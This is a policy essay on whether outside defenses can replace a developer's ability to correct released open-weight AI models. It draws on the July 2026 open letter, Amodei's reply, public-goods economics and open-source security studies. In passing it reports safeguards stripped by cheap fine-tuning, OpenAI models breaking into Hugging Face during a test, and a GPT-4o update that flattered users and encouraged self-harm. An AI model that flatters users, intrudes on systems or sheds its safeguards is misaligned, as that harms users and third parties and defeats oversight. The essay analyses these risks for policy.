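# Whether ecosystem defenses can substitute for central correction of open AI models

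## The claim, the reply and the terms

An open-weight AI model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. A closed model stays on machines that its developer controls, and people use it through an app or a programming interface. The difference matters most when someone discovers a fault after release. The developer of a closed model can change, restrict or withdraw it for every user at once, which is called central correction. The developer of an open-weight model cannot do this to copies that people have already downloaded.

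Supporters of open release hold that other parties can make up for the loss of central correction. They point to ecosystem defenses, meaning protections that come from outside the developer. Researchers review the model, and volunteers or companies publish community patches, which are corrected versions or add-ons that others may adopt. Whoever runs the model can put a downstream filter on its inputs, its outputs or the actions that follow from them, and security teams can use defensive AI to find weaknesses and respond to attacks. Critics reply that anyone who wants an uncorrected copy can keep or make one. Their least-careful-derivative argument holds that the worst usable copy determines the risk, however well people maintain the others. The two sides debated publicly in July 2026, through an open letter from much of the American technology industry and a reply from the head of Anthropic,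 the company that makes the Claude models.

### Weights, hosted models and downloaded models

A language model consists mostly of numbers, called weights or parameters, which training adjusts. After training, the model uses these fixed numbers to calculate each answer from the user's text. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss* lists 117 billion parameters for gpt-oss-120b and 21 billion for gpt-oss-20b, two open-weight models the company released in August 2025. The weights encode both a model's knowledge and its tendency to refuse dangerous requests, so anyone with a copy of them can change either. The usual method is fine-tuning, a short round of further training on new examples. People also merge models or compress them to run on cheaper machines. Any model made in these ways is a derivative, and the original project or developer is its upstream. Tamper resistance is the degree to which safeguards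 survive deliberate changes of this kind.

A hosted model runs on the developer's servers, so users can send it requests and receive answers without access to the weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by over 100 experts, lists levels of access from fully closed to fully open: models that nobody outside the company can use, models behind an app, models that other programs can call, models that customers can fine-tune through the developer's own service, models with downloadable weights, and models that also come with their training code and data. Most public releases include the weights but not the training code or data, so "open-weight" is more exact than "open source", a software term that also implies a permissive licence. Meta's Llama models, for instance, have restrictive licence conditions and come without training code.

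An open-weight model can also run on a hosting company's servers. The company can filter and monitor its customers' use of the model much as a closed developer would, but a customer who objects can run it elsewhere.

### What a developer can do after release

Once a model is in use, a developer that hosts it can retrain it and put the new version at the same address, use separate programs to filter requests and answers, monitor use, suspend accounts, and withdraw the model.

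Companies use these powers routinely. Anthropic (2026) reported that it banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026, though this figure measures effort more than success, since a banned user can try again under another name. *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (OpenAI, 2026) describes an investigation, prompted by a lead from WhatsApp, into a group in Cambodia that used ChatGPT for investment, romance and gambling frauds and to impersonate police. OpenAI disrupted the operation and shared its findings with other companies and the authorities. Companies withdraw models less often. In the summer of 2026, US export controls forced Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models offline for nearly three weeks, as Axios reported in *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026).

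Most of this ends when someone downloads the weights, as developers admit. In the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI warned that determined attackers could fine-tune the models to get around their refusals, and that the company could then neither add protections nor revoke access. It also told businesses that they might need to add their own safeguards to match those in its hosted products. OpenAI does not offer the two models in ChatGPT or through its API, so it has no accounts to suspend. The comparison below is drawn from *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026), which lists the losses one by one.

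| Power | Hosted model | Copy already downloaded |
|---|---|---|
| Retrain | The new version reaches every user at once | The developer can publish a new version; each holder decides whether to switch |
| Filter | Runs on the developer's servers | The holder can switch off any filter that came with the model |
| Monitor | The developer sees requests and answers | The developer learns of misuse only if others report it |
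| Suspend | The developer closes the account | There is no account; the developer can invoke the licence or usage policy |
| Withdraw | The developer shuts the model off | The developer can take down its own page and ask hosts to do the same |

The developer can still publish new versions and advisories, invoke licence terms and ask hosts to remove copies. Each depends on somebody else's cooperation. An advisory helps only those who read it, and licence terms can be enforced only against those whom the developer can identify and sue. Requests to hosts are probably the strongest of the four. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, removal from platforms such as Hugging Face and GitHub, where most people look for models and code, is a significant barrier to many casual malicious users. A motivated one can still find a copy stored or uploaded elsewhere. According to the same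 report, developers of open-weight models also cannot guarantee that users will adopt their updates.

Hosted models can be tampered with too. Casper and colleagues point out that several of the experiments they cite stripped safeguards through closed developers' own fine-tuning services. Thieves could also steal closed weights, and a developer has no more power over a stolen copy than over a released one, though as of December 2025 no such theft had been publicly confirmed. Central correction is therefore imperfect, and a substitute need only match what it achieves in practice.

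### The letter of 24 July 2026

Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) is an open letter to American policymakers. The chip maker was one of 25 companies and organisations that signed at launch, along with Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Hugging Face and the Linux Foundation. The programmer Simon Willison credits Microsoft with shepherding the text (Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*), while Axios described Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, as the letter's leader. By 3 August, the copy on Microsoft's website (2026) had more than 270 names, including Google, OpenAI and Amazon.

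Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model from Moonshot AI, prompted the letter. It had come close to the best American systems at a fraction of the cost, and the Trump administration was weighing action against such models, as Axios reported in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). Much of the letter therefore concerns prices, competition and freedom from dependence on one supplier. These are real benefits, but they are unrelated to how anyone repairs a faulty model.

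In the passage on safety, the signatories concede that the original developer cannot control released weights and that modified versions are "difficult to trace or reverse". They still argue against prohibition, because attackers already use advanced AI and defenders need models of comparable ability to detect, simulate and respond to attacks. They add that open models let many teams find and repair weaknesses. They also argue that closed models are dangerous because intruders can breach them, criminals can misuse them, and they can fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect. Relying on a few closed models therefore creates "single points of failure".

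Two events that summer give the argument some support. When Fable and Mythos were interrupted, customers could not keep the service running themselves, whereas a downloaded model would have kept working. Axios reports in *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* that when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a test in July, Hugging Face's staff analysed the attack with an open model because commercial closed models had refused the work.

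The argument relies heavily on an analogy with open-source software, whose source code anyone may read and change. The signatories note that such software now supports most of the internet and runs in the US military and federal agencies. They conclude from its history that transparency can be more secure than obscurity, and they suggest that the safety of AI "may depend" on letting more people test and strengthen models. The analogy is weak in at least one respect. A programmer can read source code line by line and see what a correction changes, but nobody can read 117 billion numbers that way, so outside reviewers mostly have to test a model's behaviour and infer what is wrong.

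The signatories concede the loss of control and point to defenders, reviewers and many teams in response. They never state outright that these ecosystem defenses replace central correction, but their response fully answers the concession only if the defenses do. On a more modest reading, the defenses only reduce the loss, and the other benefits of openness outweigh what remains. Policymakers would then still have to work out how large the remaining risk is.

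### Amodei's reply

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, answered on 27 July in *Our position on open-weights models*, a post on the company's website. He opened by denying that Anthropic had ever advocated a ban. He called open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good" and agreed with the signatories that open weights widen access, give customers more control and strengthen competition, at least for some uses.

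His main fear is that an authoritarian government will build AI more powerful than America's and use it for military superiority or repression. He wrote that this danger is the same whether or not the government publishes the weights, and that the worst model might be one trained in secret. Open weights do matter to his second fear, which covers cyberattacks, biological attacks and models with seriously flawed aims. He thinks open models are potentially riskier than closed ones in these cases, because guardrails and monitoring are hard to apply to them and nobody can withdraw them after release. He still rejects banning American businesses from using open models, because the people he worries about are unlikely to be running legitimate American businesses.

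Amodei disagrees with the letter on two points. He does not accept that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop, or that broad access to capabilities necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He thinks the opposite is at least as likely. In biology, for example, he argues that a sufficiently capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a pandemic weapon using easily bought materials, while defence would take years even in the best case. He cites Operation Warp Speed, the American programme that hurried Covid-19 vaccines into production.

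The disagreement is narrower than the quarrel around it suggested. The signatories had hedged their largest claims with "may", and "necessarily" is Amodei's word. His own estimate is also a judgement without data behind it, and he wrote that rigorous testing before release should settle such questions. The biological example shows that finding a weakness quickly is of little use where the repair takes years, a point the analogy with software leaves out. It does not show that the same holds for computer security, where a fix can be a few lines of code.

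Amodei asked for three measures. Two concern China: tighter control of advanced chips, and a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation, the practice of training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. The third is mandatory safety testing for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, with less capable ones exempt. He added that testing would have to be global to work, and that new training methods might yet make open models safer. OpenAI had already done a version of such testing on gpt-oss-120b. Its staff fine-tuned the model for biological and cyber harm, as an attacker might, and concluded that it still did not reach the company's threshold for high capability. The developer of an open-weight model holds every copy only until release, so it is sensible to require testing before then. Such testing cannot help with faults that come to light later, which are the faults central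 correction is meant to fix.

Washington has so far taken a different approach. The voluntary vetting plan that the White House prepared in August exempted open models (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026, *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models*). In November two members of the House of Representatives introduced a bill that would require developers to submit covered models to the National Security Agency before release and again after substantial modification (MeriTalk, *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*). By mid-November officials had not restricted Chinese open-weight models but were considering a rule requiring companies to disclose their use of them (Reuters, via NDTV, *Trump Administration Weighs Forcing US Firms To Disclose Chinese AI use*).

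Another pending bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, comes closer to central correction. It would require covered companies to keep the ability to stop or shut down their systems, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). No developer could do this for copies on other people's machines. But the bill applies only where an operator earned at least $500 million from offering the system in the previous year, so a model that its developer gives away might well not be covered.

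### Commercial interests

Both camps have money at stake, and Axios observed that a company's source of income partly predicts its view of open weights. Nvidia gains from any model that adds demand for its chips. Hugging Face hosts open models, and many other signatories build products on them and would rather not pay a closed developer for every request. Three days after the letter, Nvidia launched the Open Secure AI Alliance, a group of companies that share defensive tools.

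Anthropic sells access to closed models, so cheap rivals that customers can run themselves threaten its business. Investors valued the company at $965 billion in May 2026, and it was preparing to go public. Anthropic has also accused Chinese laboratories of copying Claude by distillation. In June it alleged that operators linked to Alibaba had used about 25,000 fraudulent accounts to collect 28.8 million exchanges, which Alibaba denied (Shivam, in *Open AI models gain industry support, but security commitments diverge*). David Sacks, a White House AI adviser, was among those who accused Anthropic of using safety to defend its business. Amodei acknowledged that a ban would shield American AI companies from competition but said that this had never been his goal.

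Commercial interest does not fully predict which side each party took. OpenAI and Google rely largely on closed models but still signed, although they abstained at first and neither joined Nvidia's alliance. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, an anti-monopoly group, told Tom's Hardware that many of the closed developers' fears are "very genuinely held" but that commercial considerations are also a major factor (*AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*). That seems right, and it applies equally to the signatories' confidence in openness, so neither side's word is good evidence here.

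### Two kinds of harm and four jobs

Whether ecosystem defenses can substitute for central correction depends a great deal on who is harmed. User-side harm falls on people who use a flawed model and would want it corrected. Casper and colleagues give the example of an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm until OpenAI reverted to an earlier version. Someone who runs a downloaded model with a similar fault has every reason to install a fix, and the obstacles are ignorance, cost and delay.

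Third-party harm falls on outsiders and is caused by an operator who may not want the model corrected. Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic sexual abuse material of children. The people who do this removed the model's safeguard or chose a version without it, so they have no interest in a corrected one. The careless operator falls between these cases. This might be a firm that built a product on an old copy and has not checked it since. It would not object to a correction, but it will not look for one.

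To substitute for central correction, ecosystem defenses would have to do four jobs: find the flaw, make a fix, get the fix into the copies in use, and limit the harm from copies that stay unfixed. The case for openness is strongest for the first job. More people can study an open-weight model, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* judges that this makes the discovery of harmful flaws more likely but doesn't guarantee it. Testing this would require evidence of who finds flaws, how soon they find them, and whether the reviewers promised in the letter examine the less famous models.

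Making a fix is harder because someone other than the developer must change the model's behaviour without damaging its other abilities, and often without the training data. Experiments can measure how well such repairs work and how long they survive further fine-tuning.

Closed and open-weight models differ most in how fixes are distributed. The developer of a closed model distributes a fix by installing it. For an open-weight model, every holder has to learn of the new version, trust it and switch. Derivatives need separate attention, because a model fine-tuned from the old weights keeps the old fault until someone repairs or rebuilds it. Relevant evidence includes counts of downloads and derivatives, and the long record of how slowly users update ordinary software.

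A closed developer has little need to limit harm from unfixed copies, because an old version stays in use only if the developer keeps it available or someone has stolen the weights. For open-weight models, limiting this harm depends on protections that work without the operator's consent, such as a platform that blocks abusive images, a bank that stops a fraudulent payment, or a laboratory supplier that screens orders for dangerous DNA sequences.

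How much these jobs help depends on the kind of harm. When users are the ones at risk, a patch that they hear about and have the means to install may protect them almost as well as central correction would. When the operator is the danger, reviewers can find the flaw and volunteers can repair it within a day, but the operator's copy will still be the old one. Protection then depends on whatever other defenses exist between that copy and the people it could harm.

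## When the least careful copy decides the risk

Keeping every copy of a model safe is a problem of shared protection, in which many people each decide how much care to take and others bear part of the consequences. Economists have studied such problems since the 1980s and found that the outcome depends heavily on how the separate efforts combine.

### Three rules for combining effort

In 1983, Jack Hirshleifer distinguished three ways that individual contributions can determine the level of a public good, a benefit that everyone shares whether or not they helped to pay for it. Hal Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* applied the distinction to computer systems, using city walls as an example. Under total effort, protection depends on the sum of everyone's work, as when all the builders strengthen one wall. Under the weakest-link rule, it depends on the smallest contribution, because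 attackers climb the wall at its lowest point. Under best shot, it depends on the largest contribution, because the city has several walls and only the highest one matters. Hirshleifer's *From weakest-link to best-shot* (1985) writes the weakest-link rule as X = min(xᵢ), where X is the community's protection and xᵢ is member i's contribution. The other two rules replace the minimum with the sum or the maximum.

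One project can follow different rules at different stages. *The Economics of Information Security*, a 2006 review by the computer scientists Anderson and Moore, observed that a program's correctness can depend on the most careless programmer, who introduces the vulnerability, while testing may depend on the sum of everyone's effort. It concluded that software companies should hire more testers and fewer but more competent programmers. The developer of an open-weight model can invite more testers, but it can't control how many people modify the model or how competent they are.

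### Who does the work

In Varian's model, participant i puts in effort xᵢ at a cost of cᵢ per unit and gains vᵢ if the system works. The probability P that it works rises with the combined effort F, though each extra unit adds less than the one before. Each participant's expected payoff is P(F)·vᵢ − cᵢ·xᵢ, and participants add effort until the expected gain from a little more no longer exceeds its cost.

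Under total effort, the participant with the highest ratio of benefit to cost does all the work. Everyone else free-rides, because by the time this person stops, further effort is no longer worthwhile for them. The same happens under best shot. Under the weakest-link rule, the participant with the lowest ratio sets the level for everyone, since nobody gains by building their part of the wall higher than the lowest part.

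Varian concludes that when everyone values a working system equally but their costs differ, adding participants makes the system more reliable under total effort and less reliable under the weakest-link rule. This is because a larger group will probably include someone with a lower cost than anyone in the smaller group, and also someone with a higher one. As an illustration, suppose that P = 1 − e^(−F), the value of a working system is 1 and costs are spread evenly between 0 and 1. With one participant, average reliability is 50% under either rule. With nine, it is 90% under total effort and 10% under weakest link, and with 99 it is 99% and 1%.

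These results come entirely from the differences between people. If all participants are identical, adding more of them does not change reliability under either rule. On this account, a crowd of reviewers helps because it is more likely to include someone unusually able or motivated, and the number of people who download a model is a poor guide to how well anyone has examined it.

The weakest-link rule also gives people more reason to contribute than its name suggests. *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) tested the prediction that people free-ride least under the weakest-link rule and most under best shot, and the experiments strongly confirmed it. Under the weakest-link rule, people who want the protection have a reason to do their share if they know that their own neglect would undo everyone's work, whereas under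 best shot they can leave the work to someone else.

### How the four jobs fit

| Job | How efforts combine | Whose effort decides the result |
|---|---|---|
| Find the flaw | Best shot if one discovery is enough; total effort if each test covers a small part of the model's behaviour | The ablest reviewer, or all reviewers together |
| Make a fix | Mostly best shot | Whoever produces the best patch |
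| Get the fix into copies in use | Weakest link for third-party harm; the share of use that the fix reaches for user-side harm | The holder of the worst usable copy, or the ordinary user |
| Limit harm from unfixed copies | Best shot among the defenses around one target; weakest link across targets | The strongest defense, or the least protected victim |

Openness is most likely to help with finding and fixing flaws, because one success can benefit everyone. But these are also the jobs people are most tempted to leave to others, so an open model may have thousands of users and few serious reviewers.

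The least careful copy decides the risk only where an attacker can choose which copy to use. A company whose customer-service model gives bad advice harms its own customers, and another company's failure to update its model does not make those customers worse off. The total harm to users depends on the average copy, so a few neglected copies add little to it.

A fraud attempted with an unfixed copy of a model may have to get past an email filter, a wary recipient and a bank, any of which can stop it. But the fraudster can also look for customers of the bank with the poorest checks, so strong defenses at the largest institutions do not necessarily protect everyone.

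### A worked example

Suppose, for illustration, that a developer publishes a fix and that 1,000 people each maintain a derivative of its model. If each maintainer independently omits the fix with probability 0.01, the chance that at least one omits it is 1 − 0.99^1000, or more than 99.99%. On average, ten derivatives will lack the fix. Even if each maintainer omitted the fix only once in 1,400 times, the chance of at least one omission would still be about one half.

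The same arithmetic supports openness when the job is to find the flaw. If each of 1,000 reviewers has a 1% chance of spotting it, the chance that at least one succeeds is also above 99.99%. But both calculations make the strong assumption that outcomes are independent. Reviewers who run the same tests tend to miss the same flaws, and maintainers who rebuild automatically from upstream tend to all receive a fix or all miss it.

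Suppose 98% of copies receive the fix and it works. If people use all the copies equally, user-side harm from this flaw falls by about 98%. If the unfixed 2% include a popular old version with 30% of all use, that harm falls by only 70%. Third-party harm may not fall at all, because attackers who want an unfixed copy can all choose one. If 100 attackers took copies at random, about two would get an unfixed one. If half of them knew how to find one and the other half still chose at random, about 51 would.

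If 100 attempts at some crime each have a 10% chance of success, ten will succeed on average without any correction. A closed developer whose central correction blocks 90% of the attempts reduces that to one. To match that result, defenses outside the model must also stop 90% of the attempts made with an uncorrected open copy.

The 90% requirement rises or falls with the circumstances. Banks and email companies also stop some attempts made with closed models. If they stop half, the closed model leaves half a success on average, and outside defenses would have to stop 95% of the attempts made with the open one. Attackers who run a model at home have no account to lose, so they may try more often, and 200 attempts instead of 100 would by itself raise the requirement from 90% to 95%. But people whom a closed developer blocks may switch to another tool. If half of them switch and succeed as often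 as before, central correction leaves 5.5 successes rather than one, and outside defenses need to stop only 45%.

### The operator who does not want the fix

The comparison with open-source software is weakest on whether users want the patch. An attack on vulnerable software usually hurts the people who run it, so they want the patch even if they are slow to install it. But people who misuse a model rely on the behaviour that a patch would remove.

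Software has a milder form of the problem. Anderson and Moore argue that systems are especially likely to fail when the person who guards them does not suffer from the failure. They cite Varian's observation in 2000 that a consumer might well spend $20 to stop a virus from destroying their own hard disk, but not to stop an attack on someone else. A typical virus of the time used infected computers to attack the website of a company such as Microsoft. They also note that American banks generally had to refund disputed card transactions, whereas British banks could usually claim that their cash machines were secure and blame the customer. The British banks' staff grew careless, and the banks suffered more fraud than American ones despite spending more on security. Still, the indifferent owner of an infected computer will usually accept a free fix, while someone who wants to misuse an AI model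 will refuse any fix.

Liability can influence careless operators. Varian finds that where protection depends on the weakest link, strict liability, which makes a party pay for a failure however careful it was, does not in general produce the right amount of effort. A negligence rule, under which a party pays only if it falls below a court's standard of due care, does better. Such a rule might persuade a firm to replace an old copy of a model, but it would have little effect on an anonymous criminal, who already faces punishment for the crime itself.

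For misuse, the better comparison is with software that attackers run themselves. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) mentions Metasploit, a free framework for testing computer security that can help its users find vulnerabilities. Defenders repair the systems that criminals might attack, because they do not expect criminals to install a safer version of the tool. Such tools have circulated for years without making computer networks unusable, which is a point in favour of open release, but patches to the tools contribute nothing to that protection.

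The misuser also doesn't need to find a careless maintainer. Even if all 1,000 maintainers in the example installed the fix, the flawed original release would remain available to anyone who kept a copy. Kapoor and colleagues note that users can pass the old version directly between their computers over peer-to-peer networks. They cite Meta's release of its first LLaMA model in March 2023 as evidence that restrictions on who may have the weights are hard to enforce. An update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) also refers to numerous open-weight models that users have deliberately fine-tuned to perform harmful tasks or to disable safeguards.

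### Who can use the worst copy

A copy is dangerous only if someone who would misuse it can find it, run it and carry out the rest of the crime. Kapoor and colleagues point out that the expertise required and the price of computing can keep people from using a model that is nominally available to all. The most dangerous copy that attackers can use therefore differs between them, since a teenager with a laptop can't run the largest models but an intelligence agency can.

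The safeguards are easy to strip. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, cites an experiment in which ten training examples, costing less than $0.20, were enough to compromise safeguards through OpenAI's own fine-tuning service. He also cites a finding by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, that a few dozen examples and a few minutes can be enough. Even if the work required rare skill, one person could do it and upload the result for everyone else, so producing an unsafe copy is also a best-shot task for attackers.

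Running a model has also become easier. Gomes describes programs such as Ollama and LM Studio, which run compressed models on consumer hardware, where no cloud company can monitor them. Kapoor and colleagues noted in 2024 that many prominent image generators could run on an iPhone or a MacBook. The largest language models still need expensive machines, but an organised group can afford these more easily than an individual can.

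The skill that the crime itself requires probably deters more people. Someone with written instructions still needs a laboratory and the practical skill to work in it, and a fraudster still has to move the money. How long this barrier lasts depends on how much of the missing skill models come to provide, so the argument applies better to the open-weight models of a given year than to open release in general.

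### Marginal risk

Even a dangerous copy that anyone can run may add little risk if equivalent tools already exist. Kapoor and colleagues define marginal risk as the extent to which open models increase the risk from intentional misuse beyond that of closed models or earlier technology such as web search. They propose six steps for assessing it. An analyst identifies the threat and who would carry it out, estimates the risk that exists without open models, and lists the existing defenses. The analyst then looks for evidence of the risk open models add, considers how easily new defenses could counter it, and states the assumptions and uncertainties.

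Kapoor and colleagues used these steps to judge seven earlier studies, each on a different kind of misuse, and found six of the analyses incomplete. They concluded that these studies, on their own, could not show that open models had increased the risks. They did not infer that the risks were low.

They then assessed the marginal risk in two cases. They judged it low for the automated detection of software vulnerabilities, because attackers had long had automated tools, there was no known case of malicious users succeeding at this with open models, and defenders could use the same models with better access to their own systems. They judged it considerable for sexual images of real people made without their consent. People had made such images with Photoshop for years, but a fine-tuned open model can depict a particular person and requires little skill. Developers of closed image models can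 enforce guardrails, but users of open models easily get around them.

The result for vulnerability detection needs new research. It dates from February 2024 and depends on the assumption that the balance between attack and defence would not change dramatically as models improved. The models behind the July break-in at Hugging Face were closed, but leading open-weight models trail closed ones by only six to twelve months, according to research that Casper and colleagues cite.

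Developers have used the same reasoning to decide on releases. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) says that OpenAI gave more weight to differential harm for gpt-oss than for earlier releases because it would have no meaningful way to intervene afterwards. OpenAI's researchers compared the model with closed models and with three Chinese open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that gpt-oss-120b scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's leading closed model on a test of tacit knowledge and troubleshooting relevant to biological risk, and that DeepSeek R1-0528 and Kimi K2 performed about as well. Someone seeking such help would therefore have gained little from the new release. The best models on the test were also within five points of the estimated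 score of human experts, so a release can add little risk even when the model is highly capable.

How much central correction is lost when an open-weight model is released depends on which equivalent tool it is compared with. If that tool is another open-weight model, nobody could have corrected it centrally either, so little is lost. If it is a closed model, the two are equivalent only until the closed developer finds and repairs the flaw, and that later difference doesn't show up in a comparison made on release day.

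Small increases in risk can also accumulate, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns. If each of ten successive releases raised the risk by 5% over the previous one, each would look harmless compared with the one before, but the last would leave the risk 63% above where it began. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) accepts that a model adds minimal risk if it only replicates cheap and accessible capabilities. It also reports that most evaluations still fail to compare models systematically with what is already available, and that later fine-tuning can invalidate the conclusions of tests done at release. The marginal-risk argument is therefore sound in principle, but it is reassuring only if someone has made the comparison and kept it up to date.

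Gomes goes further and suggests that restricting open models could increase danger by moving people from auditable services to unsupervised channels. He points to a network that smuggled at least $160 million of restricted Nvidia chips, and to a survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders in which 69% suspected or had evidence that employees were using prohibited AI tools. These are good reasons to expect evasion, but neither measures whether the people who evaded the rules caused more harm than they would have with open access.

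### Attackers, defenders and their costs

Defenses outside the model may work even against the worst copy. Kapoor and colleagues observe that an email filter can catch fraudulent messages whether a person or a model wrote them. In Varian's simple model of such contests, the chance of failure depends on the defender's effort minus the attacker's. Each side compares the cost of a unit of effort with what it stands to gain. If the defender's ratio of cost to gain is lower, the attacker gives up and the defender does just enough to deter further attacks. If the attacker's ratio is lower, the attacks continue and the defender has to make the greatest effort possible.

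Suppose, for illustration, that effort costs the defender $1 and the attacker $2 per unit, and that each stands to gain $10. Their cost-to-gain ratios are 0.1 and 0.2, so the attacker gives up. If a released model cuts the attacker's cost to 50 cents, the attacker's ratio drops to 0.05 and the outcome reverses. If it also cuts the defender's cost by three quarters, to 25 cents, the defender is ahead again. The signatories of the July letter and Amodei disagree, in effect, about which side's costs fall further. This calculation leaves out delays, such as those Amodei expects in biology.

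Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the forecast *AI 2027*, gives a more sweeping reply, quoted in the February 2026 essay *AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks*. He expects that by the time a minor laboratory releases the weights of a very dangerous model, perhaps in 2028, much stronger closed systems would detect and stop a terrorist group that used it, though he says he is not confident. His reply treats defence as a best-shot good, meaning that one overwhelmingly strong defender protects everyone. The essay objects that such a defender would need to watch most users of open models worldwide, and that closed models are not far enough ahead for anyone to build this system in time. The objection is persuasive for the next few years at least, because no government has the surveillance or the international agreement it would require.

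### The unilateralist's curse

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes a problem that resembles the least-careful-derivative argument. Several people can each take an action that would affect everyone. All of them want the common good, but each judges separately whether the action would serve it. The most optimistic person decides the outcome, so the group acts more often than it should. An earlier version of the paper, *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013), gives the example of Thomas Austin, a grazier who imported a dozen or two rabbits into Australia in 1859. Many others could have done so but had not. The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland.

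As in the example of the 1,000 maintainers, if each of N people has a probability p of wrongly judging a harmful action to be beneficial, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − (1 − p)^N. In one of the paper's cases, each person's error follows a normal distribution and the true value of the action is one standard deviation below zero. Each person then has about a 16% chance of misjudging it, and among four people, the chance that at least one acts is about 50%. The curse also applies when one person's refusal spoils a joint effort, for example if a single maintainer leaves out a fix that all the others have adopted.

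The unilateralist's curse fits the decision to release a model better than it fits later misuse. If several developers could each publish the weights of a dangerous model, the one least worried about the danger will decide for all of them. The curse also fits a well-meaning volunteer who believes adults should decide for themselves and uploads a version without refusals. Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity, under which such people should be less ready to act alone. They could share their reasoning first, allow for the chance that they are the most optimistic of the group, or defer to an institution. But someone who misuses a model has not misjudged the common good and has no reason to defer. Bostrom and colleagues also assume that an action's value does not depend on who takes it, whereas the harm from an uncorrected copy depends almost entirely on who runs it, and a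 thousand hobbyists may keep the old version without hurting anybody.

Conformity also has drawbacks. A forum essay, *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, defends people who act without general consent and notes that Bostrom and colleagues concede the historical record does not clearly support their principle. Open review depends on such people. A researcher who publishes a flaw the developer would rather keep quiet is acting unilaterally, and a community that always deferred to the developer would find fewer flaws or hear of them later.

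## How well open-source communities find flaws

According to the economists, a community finds a flaw if at least one member is able and willing to look, though most members will be tempted to leave the work to others. Open-source software provides several decades of evidence on how often someone does look and what they find.

### Linus's law

The programmer Eric Raymond gave the best-known statement of the optimistic view in *The Cathedral and the Bazaar*, a 1997 essay about how volunteers built the Linux operating system. He wrote, "Given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow," and named the rule Linus's law after Linus Torvalds, who created Linux. In his fuller version, if enough people test a program and help develop it, someone will quickly work out what is wrong in almost every case, and the fix will be obvious to someone. This version allows for exceptions and covers only people who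 test or develop the program, which excludes most of those who have a copy.

Applied to security, the law makes three claims: anyone can inspect the source code, people do inspect it, and their inspection finds security flaws. Publishing the code makes the first claim true. *Is Open Source Security a Myth?* (Schryen, 2011) quotes Elias Levy, a security specialist, who questions the second: "Sure, the source code is available. But is anyone reading it?"

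The third claim is doubtful because security flaws, or vulnerabilities, differ from ordinary bugs. An ordinary bug gets in the way of users' work, so they complain. *Who are Vulnerability Reporters?*, by Alexopoulos, Meneely and colleagues, points out that people browsing the web will not generally bump into a vulnerability. A vulnerability is something the program can do that its developers didn't intend, and it usually stays hidden until someone thinks like an attacker and looks for it.

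### How long flaws survive

How long vulnerabilities last is one measure of how well open-source review works. *Milk or Wine* (Ozment and Schechter, 2006) measured this in OpenBSD, a free operating system whose developers had long put security first. The study traced 140 vulnerabilities, reported over 7.5 years, by hand to the versions that introduced them. It classed 87 of them (62%) as foundational, meaning they were already present in the earliest version studied, released in May 1998. Half of the foundational flaws took at least 2.6 years to be found. The true median must be higher, because some of the flaws were older than that release and others were still undiscovered when the study ended.

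Continued searching did seem to leave fewer flaws to find. Reports of foundational flaws fell from 58 in the first half of the period to 28 in the second, and by one statistical estimate, people had found about two-thirds of all such flaws. But the number of reports also depends on how hard people look, which Ozment and Schechter could not measure, and they had no closed system for comparison. OpenBSD's developers had also audited their code extensively before the study began, which a company could do with secret code.

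*How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?* (Alexopoulos, Brack and colleagues, 2022) is a much larger study, covering 5,914 vulnerabilities in 11 open projects. For most of these, the researchers used the project's record of changes to estimate when the flaw was introduced. They had checked this method against 1,171 vulnerabilities of known origin. Single estimates could be wrong by years, but the errors largely cancelled out in averages. The average vulnerability survived for about four years before it was fixed. The average was about two years in Chromium, the open project behind Google's Chrome browser, and about seven in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library.

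Lifetimes also grew by about 43 days a year. Developers may have been adding flaws at least as fast as they removed them. Alexopoulos and colleagues thought this more likely than the more encouraging explanation, that developers were running out of new flaws and working through old ones, because the distribution of lifetimes had not changed shape over time. They also saw no clear effect on lifetimes in Linux from fuzzing, a technique that feeds a program malformed inputs to make it fail, although open projects had used it widely since about 2016. Fuzzers were still finding flaws more than 13 years old. But vulnerable code did not last as long as other code, so the search for flaws was having some effect.

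Shi, Zou and colleagues, in *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, extended the OpenBSD study to 2020 and added 1,630 vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser. Both programs had fewer known vulnerabilities per line of code as they aged, but newly written code was not consistently safer than old code had been when it was new. The estimates of lifetime differ a good deal between the studies:

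| Project | Median lifetime | Study | How the study dated the flaw's origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBSD | At least 961 days | Ozment and Schechter | Release of the earliest version studied |
| OpenBSD | 477 days | Shi and colleagues | Latest plausible release |
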